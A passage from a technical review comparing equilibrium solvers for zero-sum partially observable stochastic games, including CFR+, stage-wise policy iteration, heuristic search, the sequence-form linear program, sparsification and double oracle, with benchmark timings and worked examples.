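Both methods therefore get much of their speed from the reduction. Without it, CFR+ was faster than conservative policy iteration on the broadcast channel and had a lower exploitability, 0.005 compared with 0.01.

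However, grouping may not fully explain the memory problem. CFR+ finished recycling with five stages even in the runs without pruning, although it had run out of memory on that game in 2025. If grouping was switched off in these runs, the new implementation or the computer's memory must also have helped.

### Two versions of matching pennies

The values reported for matching pennies also differ between the papers. In the benchmark used by Delage and colleagues, player 1 receives 2 for a match on heads, 1 for a match on tails and −1 for a mismatch. They made the payoffs unequal so that a solver trying uniform play could not find the equilibrium by accident. If player 1 chooses heads with probability x, its expected payoff is 3x − 1 against heads and 1 − 2x against tails. These are equal at x = 2/5, so each round is worth 1/5 to player 1.

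In their version, the reward depends on a pick made one stage earlier, so the first stage gives no reward. A ten-stage game then has nine rewarded stages and a value of 1.8, matching the 2025 paper. The 2026 paper gives 2.0, which would be the value if all ten stages gave a reward. This fits the earlier suggestion that the players choose simultaneously in the 2026 version. If they do, its zero exploitability is not evidence that the averaging method is safe in the hidden-choice game.

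### Solving the whole sequence-form program

Neither of the later papers compares its solver with the sequence-form program for the whole game, but Delage and colleagues did in 2022. With a limit of one hour, the full program solved 15 of their 18 combinations of game and length, CFR+ solved 13 and heuristic search solved 10. In all 15 cases the full program was the fastest or tied for fastest, although it computed an exact solution while the others only had to bring the gap below 1%.

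Its times also compare well with those of the newer solvers. For games with four stages, the times in seconds are:

| Game | Full program (2022) | Conservative policy iteration (2026) | Point-based iteration (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 3 | 23 | 65 |
| Recycling | 13 | 42 | 56 |
| Adversarial tiger | 8 | 16 | 46 |

The running times were measured on different computers, so small differences between them mean little. But there is no evidence that breaking the problem into stages saves time on these games.

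The full program solved the recycling game with four stages in 13 seconds but failed to solve it with five stages in an hour. Heuristic search didn't solve the five-stage game either, but it returned a strategy for each player, and the two strategies' guarantees differed by 10.7% of the range of possible total rewards. Delage and colleagues attribute the search's progress to the compression, which works well in recycling because neither robot's actions affect what happens to the other robot or what the other robot observes.

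The full program is so large because of its payoff matrix, not its number of variables. With five stages, each player in recycling has at most 3,888 sequences that end at the last stage, but the matrix may need an entry for every pair of them, or up to 15 million entries. In *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (2020), Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm presented an algorithm that factors the payoff matrix into matrices with far fewer non-zero entries. This adds variables to the program but makes it much smaller overall.

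A simplified poker endgame shows why this can work. Each player holds one of n hands, numbered from weakest to strongest, and the stronger hand wins 1. Let x(i) be the weight player 1 gives to reaching the showdown with hand i. If player 2 holds hand j, player 1's payoff is the total weight on stronger hands minus the total weight on weaker ones. Written out for every j, these sums have n(n − 1) terms. Now introduce running totals

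S(j) = S(j − 1) + x(j), with S(0) = 0

With running totals S, the payoff against hand j is S(n) − S(j) − S(j − 1), which has only three terms. Once all five shared cards are on the table, there are 1,081 possible two-card hands. Ignoring ties and the fact that two players cannot hold the same card, the direct form has more than a million terms, while the form with running totals has about 6,500.

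Memory had been the main obstacle to using standard linear-program solvers, because the payoff matrix can need quadratically more space than variants of counterfactual regret minimisation designed for poker. Zhang and Sandholm's method finds structure in the payoff matrix without using the rules of poker. In their experiments on poker endgames, standard solvers were competitive with those variants.

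Another approach leaves out most of the game at first. In *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2014), Bošanský, Kiekintveld, Lisý and colleagues allow each player only a few sequences and solve the sequence-form program for this restricted game. They then compute each player's best response in the full game and add its sequences to the restricted game. They repeat these steps until neither best response improves on the restricted solution, which is then an equilibrium of the full game.

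The method saves the most time when an equilibrium uses few of the available actions. In the experiments on patrolling, board and card games, it was much faster on such games, and it saved memory even when equilibria used many actions. But in a game where each player names a number from 1 to 100 and player 1 wins if they match, both players must use all 100 numbers in equilibrium, so the restricted game has to grow until it contains every action.

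Delage and colleagues note that the exploitability of their heuristic search solver falls in a pattern similar to that of the double-oracle method. Both methods collect strategies for each player until some mixture of them forms an equilibrium. The double-oracle method adds deterministic best responses, while heuristic search stores strategies that may themselves be randomized.

### Which games suit which method

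The evidence favours solving the sequence-form program directly when the whole program fits in memory. Most of the benchmarks with up to four stages fit, and sparsification makes this possible for some games with many private hands and a regular payoff structure. Double oracle is a good choice for larger games in which players need only a few of their possible plans.

The stage-by-stage solvers do best in long games where most histories become equivalent. Conservative policy iteration is the strongest of the three at 100 stages, but point-based iteration can be more accurate in games of seven to ten stages if there is time to cover more occupancy states. Heuristic search is much slower, but it is the only one of the three that finishes with proven bounds on both players' strategies.

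Long poker games have many private hands and many possible betting sequences, and hands of different strength are not equivalent. Counterfactual regret minimisation has the best record in these games. Programs that combine it with search and neural networks have beaten top human players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

The benchmarks include no long game of that kind. The pursuit–evasion games have the most private histories, but the 2025 experiments ran them for at most four stages and the 2026 experiments left them out. The long games have at most four hidden states and three actions per player, and their results depend heavily on grouping. None of the three papers applies grouping to the full sequence-form program, so it is unclear how much of the advantage in long games comes from working stage by stage and how much from having fewer histories.
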